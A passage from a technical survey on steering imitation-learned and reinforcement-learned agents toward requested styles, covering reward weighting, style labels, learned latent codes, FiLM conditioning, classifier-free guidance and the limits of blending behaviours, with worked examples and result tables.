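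Cilan and Özgövde also trained a version of CARI in their game and plotted the behaviour of both policies over 1,000 games. UBCL's games filled the middle of the plot as well as its edges, while CARI's clustered near the edges. This is at least partly because of how the reward is calculated. The three shares of the score add up to 1. If the user gives coins, diamonds and kills weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an even split earns a reward of 0.33 but collecting only coins earns 0.5, so the best policy ignores diamonds and kills, just as it would with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the user instead sets a target of half coins, the reward is highest when half of the score comes from coins.

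UBCL matched the score-related targets best. Its largest errors were in the distance from the teammate, which also depends on the teammate, who has a separate target. The agents also moved more than requested, perhaps because a player who hardly moves can't meet the other targets. To imitate a particular person, a user would average the six numbers over that person's recent games and enter the results. Cilan and Özgövde leave a study with human players to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the agent would resemble the person.

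An agent that matches its target totals exactly might still not play like a human, because many different ways of playing produce the same totals. Le Pelletier de Woillemont's team warn that in a long game an agent could reach its target in a way that no human would. For example, a racing agent given a moderate average speed as its target could alternate between full throttle and standing still. Adding measurements would rule out more of these behaviours, but the designer has to think of what to measure.

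### Labels computed from demonstrations

Demonstrations show how people reach their totals as well as what the totals are. If a program can measure the style of each recording, a designer can use a large unsorted archive and still give the input a definite meaning. Justesen, González Duque and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations*, did this with 7,777 recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Their policy decides what to build next, and a scripted program carries out the details. Training has four steps:

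1. Extract the state-action pairs from every recording.
2. Describe each game by the proportions of the different army units that the player produced, and compress this description to two numbers, b.
3. Attach b to every state-action pair from that game.
4. Train a network by behavioural cloning to predict the action from the state and b.

The compression uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the games differ most and keeps only the first few. The user then steers by choosing a point on a two-dimensional map of strategies. The team had also tried a single dimension, but neighbouring points could produce very different behaviour because a single line has to place many unlike armies next to each other. Two dimensions ease this problem but are harder to interpret, because each axis mixes the proportions of many units and has no simple name.

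The input can also be set automatically. Between games, Justesen's team let an algorithm choose among several points on the map by picking the one with the highest value of

X̄ⱼ + C · √(2 ln t / nⱼ).

X̄ⱼ is the average result with point j so far, nⱼ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, t is the total number of trials and C is a constant. The second term is large for points with few trials, so the algorithm keeps exploring before it settles on a strategy. The policy adapted this way did better against one of the game's built-in opponents than a policy trained by ordinary imitation.

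A label for a whole game is a blunt instrument, because it attaches to every action in the game, including those that players of all styles have in common. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, give the example of drivers who overtake on the left or on the right. Only the moments around the overtaking reveal the style, and the ordinary driving before it says little. They therefore multiply each recorded action's contribution to the cloning loss by

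p(z | s, a) / p(z),

where z is the style label. The numerator is the probability of the style given the state and action, and the denominator is how common the style is overall. If half of the recordings show overtaking on the left, an action that occurs equally often in both styles gets a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1. One that occurs only when drivers pass on the left gets a weight of 2. If only a tenth of the examples of some action come from drivers who pass on the left, its weight in learning that style is 0.2. To estimate these ratios, the team train a network to distinguish the true labels of recorded actions from labels drawn at random.

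The tests used tracking data from professional basketball players, with labels for where a player's run ended and how sharply it curved. The policy reached the requested type of destination in 90% to 93% of cases, compared with 73% to 84% for cloning with the same labels but equal weights. It produced the requested curvature in 79% to 82% of cases, compared with 66% to 72% for cloning. The gains were less consistent on recordings of people playing Atari games. When the style was how widely the player roamed, a different method with the same labels did slightly better, probably because such a style is hard to infer from single actions. The weights also can't improve on poor demonstrations, since the policy still copies them.

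### The runner who trips

Labels create a problem that better weights don't solve. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026) describe a runner that trips while the user is still asking for fast running. The recordings include people on the ground and runs labelled "fast", but no recording of someone on the ground carries that label, so cloning gives the policy no example of what to do.

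The runner should get up first, because it can run fast only once it is standing. Working this out requires planning several steps ahead and possibly combining recordings. One recording may show someone getting up and walking off slowly, and another may show a walker breaking into a run, but none shows the whole sequence. The team's method, Style-Conditioned Implicit Q-Learning (SCIQL), learns to join such pieces by reinforcement learning from the recordings alone.

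One method starts with a labelling function, a short program that assigns each time step to a category such as slow, medium or fast. The function looks at a window of steps around the current one, so the label can change during a recording. For speed or height, the window usually contains little more than the step itself. Detecting whether an agent is turning left or right takes 11 steps, and measuring the radius of its turn takes 51. Short windows avoid crediting an action for a style that appears only much later.

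The labels then become a reward. In principle, the reward for taking action a in state s when the user has requested style z is

r(s, a, z) = p(z | s, a),

the probability that such a step has the label z in the recordings. In practice, the team found that a simpler version works as well as anything else they tried. The reward is 1 if the recorded step has the requested label and 0 if it doesn't.

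The next step, relabelling, deals with the fallen runner. For each recorded step, the program draws a requested style at random from the whole dataset, regardless of the style the recording shows. It can therefore use a recording of someone getting up slowly to estimate how useful each movement would be for running fast. Getting up earns no immediate reward, but it leads to states from which fast running is possible. SCIQL learns this by estimating Q(s, a, z), the future style reward after taking action a, and V(s, z), the value of the state itself. When fitting V, it penalises underestimates more than overestimates (0.7 against 0.3), which pulls V towards the value of the better recorded actions. The method never has to estimate the value of an action that no recording contains.

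Suppose the runner needs 20 steps to get up and reach full speed, and then keeps running. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future style reward is 0.99²⁰ / (1 − 0.99), or about 82. If the runner first lies still for ten steps, the reward is about 74. The advantage, A = Q − V, is therefore higher for getting up at once. SCIQL trains the policy by cloning, but weights each recorded action by e^(βA), with β usually 3, so the policy mostly copies the actions that lead towards the requested style.

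Petitbois's team measured the percentage of time steps at which the agent showed the requested style. The table gives averages over all styles tested in each task. "Future labels" is a version of cloning that also relabels, but only with styles that occur later in the same recording.

| Task | Cloning with labels | Yang's weighting | Future labels | SCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing circles | 58.6 | 58.9 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
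| Two-legged runner, one style per recording | 51.2 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 78.0 |
| Two-legged runner, changing styles | 52.0 | 52.6 | 31.7 | 78.9 |
| Humanoid, starts standing | 89.1 | 79.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Humanoid, starts lying down | 47.1 | 44.6 | 33.2 | 83.5 |

SCIQL's lead is largest in the last row, which is close to the case of the fallen runner. When the humanoid starts on its feet, relabelling without planning does as well as SCIQL. Relabelling with future labels scores low on recordings with changing styles because it can learn from misleading examples. If a runner speeds up and later slows down, this method treats the acceleration as a good example of how to be slow. SCIQL avoids this mistake because it estimates that accelerating is a poor way to become slow.

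SCIQL has some weaknesses that its average scores don't show. In one set of circle-drawing tests, it turned in the requested direction 83% of the time, while simple cloning with labels did so 100% of the time. The agent can turn either way from almost anywhere, so relabelling isn't needed and adds noise. The team report that drawing labels from the recorded step itself restores the performance. SCIQL also took about 35 minutes to train on the simpler tasks, compared with 3 for cloning. All of its recordings came from scripted or trained agents, whose styles are probably cleaner than people's. SCIQL can only join pieces of recorded behaviour, so if no recording shows the runner getting up from the ground, the trained runner won't get up either.

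Users usually want the agent to do its task well in addition to following the style, and the two can conflict. A crawling robot covers less ground than a running one, so an algorithm that simply adds the two goals together may abandon crawling. SCIQL combines the style advantage A_style with a task advantage A_task through a gate:

A_total = A_style + σ(A_style) · A_task.

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0. Suppose a robot is asked to crawl, and standing up has a style advantage of −2 and a task advantage of 3. A plain sum gives +1, which favours standing up. The gate instead multiplies the task advantage by σ(−2) = 0.12, so the total becomes −2 + 0.12 × 3 = −1.64 and the robot keeps crawling. A large enough task advantage would still outweigh the style advantage. In the experiments, the gate improved task performance on nearly every dataset without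 reducing how closely the agents followed the requested style. The exception was a set of short recordings of the two-legged runner, where the agents followed the style less closely.

SCIQL's labels are categories, so a user can ask for slow, medium or fast but not for a speed between slow and medium. A designer could define narrower categories, though each would have fewer examples. The team also list handling many criteria at once as future work.

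### Codes learned without labels

A labelling function works only for styles that somebody can define. Speed is easy to measure, but a designer may have recordings of racing games without knowing what distinguishes the players. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy a latent code c whose meaning emerges during training. It builds on GAIL, which gives a policy no incentive to separate the styles in mixed recordings, so the policy could ignore an extra input.

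InfoGAIL adds a reward for using the code. At the start of an episode, the program draws c at random, for example 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the policy acts with that code. A further network, Q, observes the behaviour and tries to guess which code the policy received. The policy earns more when the guess is right, so it learns to behave recognisably differently under each code, while the discriminator keeps both behaviours close to something in the recordings. The added reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the trajectory τ, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

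I(c; τ) ≥ E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c).

H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before observing the behaviour, and equals 0.69 for two equally likely codes. If the policy ignores the code, Q can do no better than chance, so the first term is log 0.5 = −0.69 and the bound is 0. If the two behaviours are easy to tell apart, the first term approaches 0 and the bound approaches 0.69. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) derives nearly the same objective, with a network that infers the code from individual state-action pairs. After training, the same network can assign a human recording the code that it estimates would most probably have produced it.

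Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, reverse the order and infer the codes first. As Yang and colleagues describe it, their method uses a variational autoencoder to turn each demonstration into a continuous code. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder reads an entire recording and outputs a distribution q(z | τ) over codes, and the decoder, which here contains the policy, has to reproduce the recorded actions from the states and a code drawn from that distribution. In simplified form, training maximises

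E[Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, z)] − KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that move away from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a bell curve centred on zero, which keeps the codes of different recordings in a common region. The code has to carry the information about the actions that the states don't provide, so it tends to capture how the demonstrator behaves.

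Training only in this way is a form of behavioural cloning, so the policy drifts off course as cloned policies do. Wang's team therefore train it further by adversarial imitation. They encode a demonstration, run the policy with the resulting code and give the same code to the discriminator. The policy gets a high reward only if it resembles demonstrations with that code. It can't succeed by imitating one easy style for every code, which protects it from the mode collapse that affects GAIL on varied data.

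Neither objective includes a term for the distinctions a user cares about. Suppose the racing archive contains careful and reckless drivers, and each driver also prefers to overtake on one side. With two codes, InfoGAIL could satisfy its objective by using one code for overtaking on the left and the other for overtaking on the right, with careful and reckless driving mixed in both. Even if it separates careful from reckless driving, nothing determines which style gets code 0, and another training run may swap them. In a continuous code, the bell curve has the same shape in every direction, so nothing makes recklessness line up with one axis. Increasing the first number might make the car faster, shift its line through the bends and change its overtaking side at once.

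InfoGAIL may well identify the salient factors in the demonstrations, as Li, Song and Ermon say, but the factors that vary most in the data are not necessarily the ones the user wants to control. Yang's team used labels because, in their view, styles found without them are uncontrolled and researchers can often judge them only by inspection. Their experiments don't settle whether this is true. InfoGAIL followed requested styles less well than their own method, but they had given it the labels as an additional input to make the comparison fair, so they did not test how well it finds styles without labels.

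Learned codes are most useful when the user doesn't need to know what the numbers in them mean. A user can make a car drive like a particular person by encoding a recording of that person's driving and passing the result to the policy. Making the car drive a little more carefully is harder, because the user must first find a direction in the code that changes caution and little else.

### How the three approaches compare

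| | Hand-written rewards | Labels computed from demonstrations | Learned codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sets | Coefficients for events (CARI), or targets for measured quantities (CARMI, UBCL) | A category, or a point on a map of measured behaviour | A code found by trial or taken from a recording |
| Labelling cost | No labels, but the designer has to choose the events or measurements. CARMI also needs players' totals. | One short program per criterion, plus a varied archive of recordings | None before training, but somebody has to work out afterwards what the codes do |
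| Readability | Coefficients are easy to read as incentives but don't reveal the resulting behaviour. Targets state the result directly. | High for named categories, lower when the program compresses many measurements into a few | Low, and the meaning can change between training runs |
| Intermediate values | Coefficients accept them but can still produce extreme behaviour. Targets support them if the game allows the requested combination. | Possible with continuous measurements, but not between SCIQL's categories | Continuous codes accept them, without any guarantee that the behaviour is halfway in a sense the user would recognise |

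## How the network reads the input, and how its effect is strengthened

A conditioning input with a clear meaning can still have little effect. Training changes a network only in ways that improve its score, and the input improves the score very little if the observation already predicts the demonstrated action.

### Why a network can ignore its input

Suppose a designer trains a network to imitate the racing recordings, and at one bend the careful driver always eases off while the reckless driver always accelerates. The loss for each recorded action is −log π(a | s, c), which is 0 when the network gives that action a probability of 1. If each driver supplied half of the recordings, a network that ignores c does best by giving each action a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is 0.69. A network that uses c can reduce the loss to 0, so training pushes strongly towards using it.

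Suppose the careful driver supplied 99% of the recordings. A network that ignores c assigns a probability of 0.99 to easing off, and its average loss is 0.056. Using c would reduce that loss only slightly, but when a user asks for reckless driving, the car eases off 99 times out of 100.

The general rule is

H(a | s) − H(a | s, c) ≤ H(c | s),

where H measures uncertainty. The left side is the most that the input can take off the loss, and the right side is how uncertain the input remains once the state is known. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives this bound for vision-language-action models, the robot policies that take images and written instructions. In much of their training data, each scene appears with only one task, so the image gives away the instruction and the right side is close to 0. The paper concludes that training produces a policy that ignores language. The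 bound alone doesn't establish this, because a small gain is still a gain. *APT* (2026) supplies a further step: a policy that needs only the image is simpler, so training from a random start tends towards it.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by deleting the instructions given to three such policies in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. The tasks in the last column all use the same scene, and only the instruction identifies the goal.

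| Policy | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, same scene for every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |

A policy that succeeds without an instruction may still use instructions when it has them, since guessing the task from the scene is sensible when there is nothing else to go on. The team got stronger evidence of neglect by keeping the familiar scenes but asking for a different, feasible task. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials, and in 60.9% it completed the task it had trained on in that scene. Missing skills may explain some of these failures but not all of them, because in one group of scenes, average success on the same requests rose from 20% to 40% when the team removed the object of the original task.

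The racing car could have a similar problem within a single episode. The network can often infer the style from the car's speed. If the user asks for careful driving while the car is at full speed, the speed and the input indicate different styles, and the recordings contain few examples of what to do. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* describes a related failure in robots whose policy receives its own recent actions as an input. After missing a bottle, one robot carried on to the bin as if it were holding it, although the camera showed that it wasn't. When the team cut the number of recent actions from four to one, successful T-shirt folds rose from five to eight out of ten trials.

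The most direct remedy is to make the input hard to guess. MultiGAIL and CARI draw their weights at random before every episode, so the weights cannot be inferred from the first observation, and the reward depends on them. When the set of recordings is fixed, designers can add labels. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* expands about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands, including movements and image coordinates, so that one scene appears with many different requests. *LangForce* (2026) instead changes the objective to reward actions that reveal more about the instruction than the image does. Yang's team similarly used weights to pick out the actions that distinguish one style from another.

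### Appending the input or modulating the features

How the input enters the network also affects how easily training can make use of it. The simplest way is to append c to the observation. The first layer then computes

h = f(W_s s + W_c c + b),

where the W's are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned constant and f is a simple nonlinear function. The term W_c c is the same in every state, so at this layer the input can only shift the sums that go into f.

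Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which came from work on answering questions about images, acts on features inside the network:

h′ = γ(c) · h + β(c).

Both γ and β are learned functions of the input. Suppose a feature h equals 0.2 when the next bend is far away and 0.8 when it is near. Adding a β of 0.3 gives 0.5 and 1.1, which leaves the difference at 0.6. Multiplying by a γ of 1.5 instead gives 0.3 and 1.2, which increases the difference to 0.9. Setting the input for careful driving can therefore make the car more sensitive to an approaching bend. A γ of 0 would switch the feature off. Later layers can learn similar effects from an appended input, but FiLM provides them directly.

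In a 2022 drone study, Bauersfeld and colleagues compared ways of giving the conditioning input to the network. The input set the drone's maximum thrust, from 1.6 to 4.5 times its weight, and the reward penalised exceeding that limit. They trained every policy by PPO in simulation and tested it at 14 settings on their hardest track, against specialists trained for one setting each. Some versions received the setting as a single number, and others as a category with one input per level. The multi-head version had a separate output layer for each level. Another version, "augmented FiLM", used the input to modulate the network's features and also appended it to the observation.

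| Design | Average extra lap time | Largest extra lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Appended number | 2.63% | 3.52% |
| Appended category | 3.25% | 5.98% |
| Multi-head, category | 3.23% | 4.23% |
| FiLM, number | 2.80% | 3.64% |
| Augmented FiLM, number | 0.54% | 1.62% |
| Augmented FiLM, category | 3.82% | 4.69% |

Plain FiLM was slightly slower than appending the number, but the two FiLM designs that took a number were the only ones to complete the track at the lowest thrust, where all the others crashed. Augmented FiLM with a number was clearly the fastest, although its lead may be partly luck, because each figure in the table comes from the best of three training runs. When the team averaged three runs of augmented FiLM to compare network sizes, even the best size was 2.09% slower than the specialists, so differences between runs may be almost as large as those between designs. Augmented FiLM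 also came within 2% of the specialists on the real drone, where the appended number was 4.52% slower.

Bauersfeld's team also suggest that conditioning worked so well here because the drone's speed, plotted along the lap, has nearly the same shape at every thrust setting. One flight is therefore roughly a stretched version of another. On a simple square track, the conditioned policy was 4.6% faster than the specialists, perhaps because it could learn from all the settings. Scaling and shifting shared features may help less with styles that need different kinds of movement, such as da Silva's throws to the left and right.

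Larger robot policies often use adaptive layer normalisation, a close relative of FiLM, or attention, which lets the part that computes the action draw on individual pieces of the input. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* compares the two for passing on what the robot sees, and which one did better depended on the policy. In a policy built on a vision-language model, adaptive layer normalisation achieved 61% average task progress and attention 12%. In a policy with a smaller image encoder, attention achieved 59% and adaptive layer normalisation 47%.

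### Conditioning on the operator's identity

In the same project, the team also tested style as an input, using differences in skill among the robot operators. For T-shirt folding, they added an anonymous operator number to the written task description, but left it out of some training examples so that the policy could also work without it. One operator contributed 1,183 recordings averaging 59 seconds. Another contributed 226, which averaged 205 seconds and ended in poorer folds.

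The team then ran one trained policy with each operator's number and with no number, changing nothing else. Each condition had ten trials on two unfamiliar shirts, with a limit of 390 seconds. They also tested a policy trained without operator numbers and another trained only on the faster operator's recordings.

| Training data | Request | Score out of 5 | Completed | Average time | High, medium and low quality folds |
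|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operators, no numbers | Task only | 3.8 | 4 of 10 | 302 s | 2, 2, 0 |
| Faster operator only | Task only | 3.3 | 2 of 10 | 369 s | 1, 0, 1 |
| All operators, with numbers | Faster operator | 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 237 s | 4, 3, 1 |
| All operators, with numbers | Task only | 4.4 | 6 of 10 | 247 s | 1, 4, 1 |
| All operators, with numbers | Slower operator | 4.0 | 5 of 10 | 277 s | 1, 1, 3 |

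Conditioning the shared policy on the better operator worked much better than training a policy on that operator's recordings alone, probably because the shared policy could also learn from everyone else's. Fold quality also changed in the expected direction. With ten trials per condition, though, a difference between eight completions and five could easily be due to chance.

The times are weaker evidence that the policy copied each operator's pace, because an unfinished trial counts as 390 seconds. If every unfinished trial ran to the limit, the completed trials averaged about 199 seconds with the faster operator's number and 164 with the slower operator's. This would fit the team's observation that the robot often flattened the shirt again when imitating the better operator, but moved on more readily when imitating the other. The number seems to have changed how thorough the robot was more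 than how fast it moved.

### Classifier-free guidance

If the policy responds to the input but too weakly, a user can amplify the response without further training. Classifier-free guidance does this by comparing two predictions:

1. During training, the program sometimes leaves out the input, so that the same network learns both π(a | s, c) and π(a | s).
2. At test time, the network makes one prediction with the input and one without it.
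3. The program starts from the prediction without the input and moves towards the other by a factor w:

guided = without + w · (with − without).

The policy ignores the input when w is 0, behaves as the ordinary conditioned policy when w is 1, and responds more strongly to the input when w is larger. This method, called guidance, comes from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image, or here an action, in a series of small steps. The network predicts the direction of each step, and guidance changes that direction.

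Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, show that under ideal conditions the guided actions follow

π_w(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · [π(a | s, c) / π(a | s)]^w.

The ratio is large for actions that are more typical of the requested behaviour than of the data as a whole. Suppose that a stands for acceleration, that its unconditioned distribution is a bell curve with mean 0, and that requesting reckless driving moves the mean to 1 with the same variance σ². The ratio is then proportional to exp(a/σ²), so

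π_w(a | s) ∝ exp(−a²/2σ²) · exp(wa/σ²) ∝ exp(−(a − w)²/2σ²).

This is a bell curve with mean w. Setting w = 2 gives a mean of 2, which is twice as far from the average as the requested style. If σ is 0.2, this mean is five standard deviations beyond the reckless driver's mean and may lie outside anything demonstrated.

With a fixed list of actions, guidance can make the policy favour some actions more strongly, but it can't add new ones. If conditioning on careful driving raises the probability of braking from 0.5 to 0.8, and accelerating is the only other option, a w of 2 raises it to 0.94. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) applies a similar mixture of conditioned and unconditioned outputs to policies trained by PPO, without a diffusion model.

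Frans's team tested guidance on policies that receive a goal as input, in 24 simulated tasks. With w = 3, success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in a task where a robot uses camera images to move a cube. Success generally increased with w, but it fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters and remained at 0% on some puzzles.

Fang's team applied the formula directly to the robot's final actions. This raised π0.5's success on the conflicting requests from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separate policy trained only on images supplied the prediction without the instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT, success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The formula amplifies the difference between the two predictions, so it has little effect when they are nearly the same. Setting w too high made the robot's movements less accurate, so the team used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

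Guidance worked best together with a little more data. On a real robot, the team gave π0.5 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and up to two of each alternative. They then tested four alternatives, ten times each:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

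All eight guided successes without demonstrations came from one task. Guidance can only bring out skills that the policy already has.

Surprisingly, the standard training recipe, which leaves out instructions at random, lowered success. When Fang's team trained π0.5 this way and then applied guidance, it succeeded on 3.7% of one group of requests, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary policy without guidance. They think the missing instructions weakened the policy's use of language. That is likely in scenes that make the task obvious, because every example without an instruction trains the network to act on the image alone. An image of a crumpled shirt doesn't show who is operating the robot, which may be why omitting the operator's number caused no such trouble.

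Guidance can also amplify the wrong part of the response. An instruction may help a robot find the named object in the image, or it may trigger a familiar movement towards the place where that object usually stands. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that comparing predictions with and without the whole instruction mixes these two effects. Its method separates them, strengthening the instruction's effect on finding the object and suppressing its effect on the familiar movement.

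### Asking for better-than-average actions

The input can also describe how well the demonstrator did. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot policy with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. If it estimates 100 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 40, the robot is on course to finish in 90, so the actions in between have an advantage of 10. They count as positive if this exceeds a threshold for the task. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, and at run time the user sets the input to "Advantage: positive".

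After practising with this method, the robot completed more than twice as many espresso and varied-laundry tasks per hour and failed about half as often. Those gains come from the whole procedure, which also adds new attempts and human corrections to the data. A comparison on the same data better isolates the effect of the learning method. In that comparison, policies trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and a form of weighted cloning, folded far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour than the conditioned policy.

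Amin's team omit the label from 30% of training examples so that they can use guidance, but they rely mainly on the threshold for labelling actions as positive. They usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they raised it until only about 10% did. Raising the threshold makes the request for positive behaviour more demanding while keeping it tied to actions in the data. A high guidance factor can push actions to the edge of what the policy has learned and make the robot move too aggressively, so the team keep the factor between 1.5 and 2.5 when they use guidance.

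In *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence's next version, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) replace the single label with several. They label each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and mark the segments where the robot makes a mistake. At run time they request quality 5, no mistakes and a duration shorter than most recordings of that task. They also apply guidance to these labels, with weights of 1.3 to 2.2. Their formula starts from the conditioned prediction, so these weights correspond to a w of 2.3 to 3.2.

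Without the labels, the policy did worse on every task in the comparison, with the largest loss in tasks completed per hour. With labels, a designer can therefore train on poor recordings without making the policy average them with good ones. The team always asks for the highest quality, so these results don't show whether a request for quality 3 would produce work halfway between the worst and the best.

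## What lies between two behaviours

A user who asks for half careful and half reckless driving could mean at least three things. The policy could choose one of the two behaviours at random, with equal probability, before each race and keep to it until the finish. It could choose again at every step, so that each action comes from one driver or the other. Or it could drive in a single way that lies between the two. On an open straight, the average throttle can be the same in all three cases, so a measurement pooled over many races may not distinguish them. But the driving and the risk of a crash are quite different.

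### Two ways round an obstacle

In a simple example, an obstacle lies ten steps ahead of the car. One driver always passes it on the left and the other on the right. Each step moves the car one unit left or right, and the car must be at least six units from the centre line to get past.

| Meaning of "half and half" | What the car does | Races that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss before each race | Ends up ten units to one side | 0% |
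| Coin toss at every step | Weaves and usually stays near the centre | 89% |
| Average of the two actions | Drives straight ahead | 100% |

With a coin toss at every step, the car gets past only if at least eight of the ten tosses agree, which happens about 11% of the time. A policy cloned from the pooled recordings would do better, because once the car has moved left, the only recordings of that state come from the driver who passes on the left.

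Averaging the two actions does worst, although each is good on its own. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots in *From Noise to Control*. When demonstrations take incompatible paths, behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss produces their average, which may be physically infeasible.

What an intermediate input should mean depends on the situation as well as the user. A designer who fills a race with twenty computer-controlled cars may want ten careful ones and ten reckless ones. A passenger probably wants a compromise on the open road and a firm decision at an obstacle.

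### Why reward weights can act like a switch

MultiGAIL and CARI add several rewards together, using weights that the user sets. This is a form of scalarisation, which means turning several rewards into one number. Whether intermediate weights produce compromises between the behaviours depends on how good the available compromises are.

For example, a driving policy could earn one reward for careful driving and another for reckless driving. A fully careful policy earns (10, 0) and a fully reckless one earns (0, 10). The table shows the weighted sum of the two rewards for these policies and for two possible compromises, earning (4, 4) and (7, 7).

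| Weight on careful driving | Careful (10, 0) | Reckless (0, 10) | Compromise (4, 4) | Compromise (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

If the only compromise is worth (4, 4), no weighting selects it, because the better of the two extremes always earns at least 5. As the user moves the weight from 0 to 1, the car drives recklessly until the weight reaches 0.5 and then switches to careful driving. If the compromise is worth (7, 7) instead, it is the best choice for every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. The input then selects among three behaviours, and moving the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 does not change how the car drives.

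Behaviour can change smoothly only if there are many good compromises between the two extremes. Suppose the best available policies earn rewards x for careful driving and y for the other behaviour, with x² + y² = 100. Each weight then selects a different policy. Equal weights give rewards of about (7.1, 7.1), and a weight of 0.25 on careful driving gives about (3.2, 9.5). If the rewards instead trade off one for one, so that x + y = 10, every weight except 0.5 selects an extreme. Cilan and Özgövde's game had this kind of trade-off, and CARI's behaviour in it clustered near the extremes.

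A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other available policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. The (4, 4) policy is on the frontier when the only alternatives are the two extremes, since each extreme is worse on one of the rewards. On a chart with one reward on each axis, the weights fix the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means moving that line in from the top right until it touches a policy. If a policy sits in a dent in the frontier, the line always touches another policy first. In general, then, no choice of weights makes a weighted sum select a policy in a non-convex part of the frontier.

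If a policy C lies in a dent, some mixture of two other policies, A and B, scores higher than C on every reward. For any weights, the mixture then has a higher weighted sum than C. The mixture's sum can't exceed the larger of the sums for A and B, so at least one of those two policies also has a higher sum than C. For the (4, 4) policy, the mixture is the midpoint of the extremes, (5, 5).

A policy that tosses a coin before each race to choose between the two behaviours achieves exactly this midpoint on average. Allowing such policies fills in every dent in the frontier, but only by alternating between extremes, so a passenger who wanted a compromise still gets a fully reckless drive half the time.

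One reply is to use non-linear scalarisation, which combines the rewards in some other way than adding them up. For example, the best possible score on each reward here is 10, so a designer could judge each policy by its largest weighted shortfall and choose the policy for which this is smallest:

max[w(10 − x), (1 − w)(10 − y)].

At equal weights, each extreme has a shortfall of 5, while the (4, 4) policy has a shortfall of 3. The formula selects the (4, 4) policy for weights from 0.375 to 0.625.

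Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards over the steps of an episode, but a non-linear formula such as the largest shortfall is not such a sum. The best next action can also depend on what the agent has earned so far, so the policy needs its running totals as an input. The designer must also decide whether to apply the formula to each race or to the average over many races. The coin-tossing policy averages (5, 5), a shortfall of 2.5, which beats the compromise, but its shortfall in any one race is 5. To get a compromise, the designer has to apply the formula to each race.

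UBCL's measured targets are a practical form of non-linear scalarisation, because the reward depends on the distance from a target and the policy observes its own measurements. MultiGAIL's curved reward also favours intermediate actions over extreme ones, but its blends were still unequal.

### Arranging behaviours by similarity

With learned codes, a user can also blend two demonstrated behaviours by giving the policy a code between theirs. But training a code only to describe demonstrations doesn't ensure that similar behaviours get similar codes, so the code in between may produce a behaviour unrelated to either. Zhang's team, which includes da Silva and Konidaris from the dart-throwing study, addressed this with Parameterized Diffusion Policy (PDP), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

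An ordinary diffusion policy can behave differently depending on its starting noise, for example passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. In principle, a user could steer by choosing the noise, but the noise contains as many numbers as the action sequence it turns into, and a small change to it can have a large and unpredictable effect. PDP adds a short code z that determines the behaviour, so the noise produces only small variations in it.

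At the start of training, the program measures how much each pair of demonstrations differs. It reduces each demonstration to a trace, such as the successive positions of a robot's gripper, and compares the traces by dynamic time warping. This method matches each point in one trace with one or more points in the other, without going backwards, so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. To find this minimum, the program calculates the smallest total up to each pair of points in turn. It adds the distance between the two points to the smallest of three earlier totals, which are those for the pairs one point back in the first trace, in the second trace or in both.

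Suppose one gripper moves through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, while another pauses at the start and moves through 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding up the differences between their positions at each of the first four steps gives 3. Dynamic time warping matches both of the second gripper's zeros to the first gripper's zero and gives a total difference of 0.

PDP uses a soft version, which replaces the minimum with

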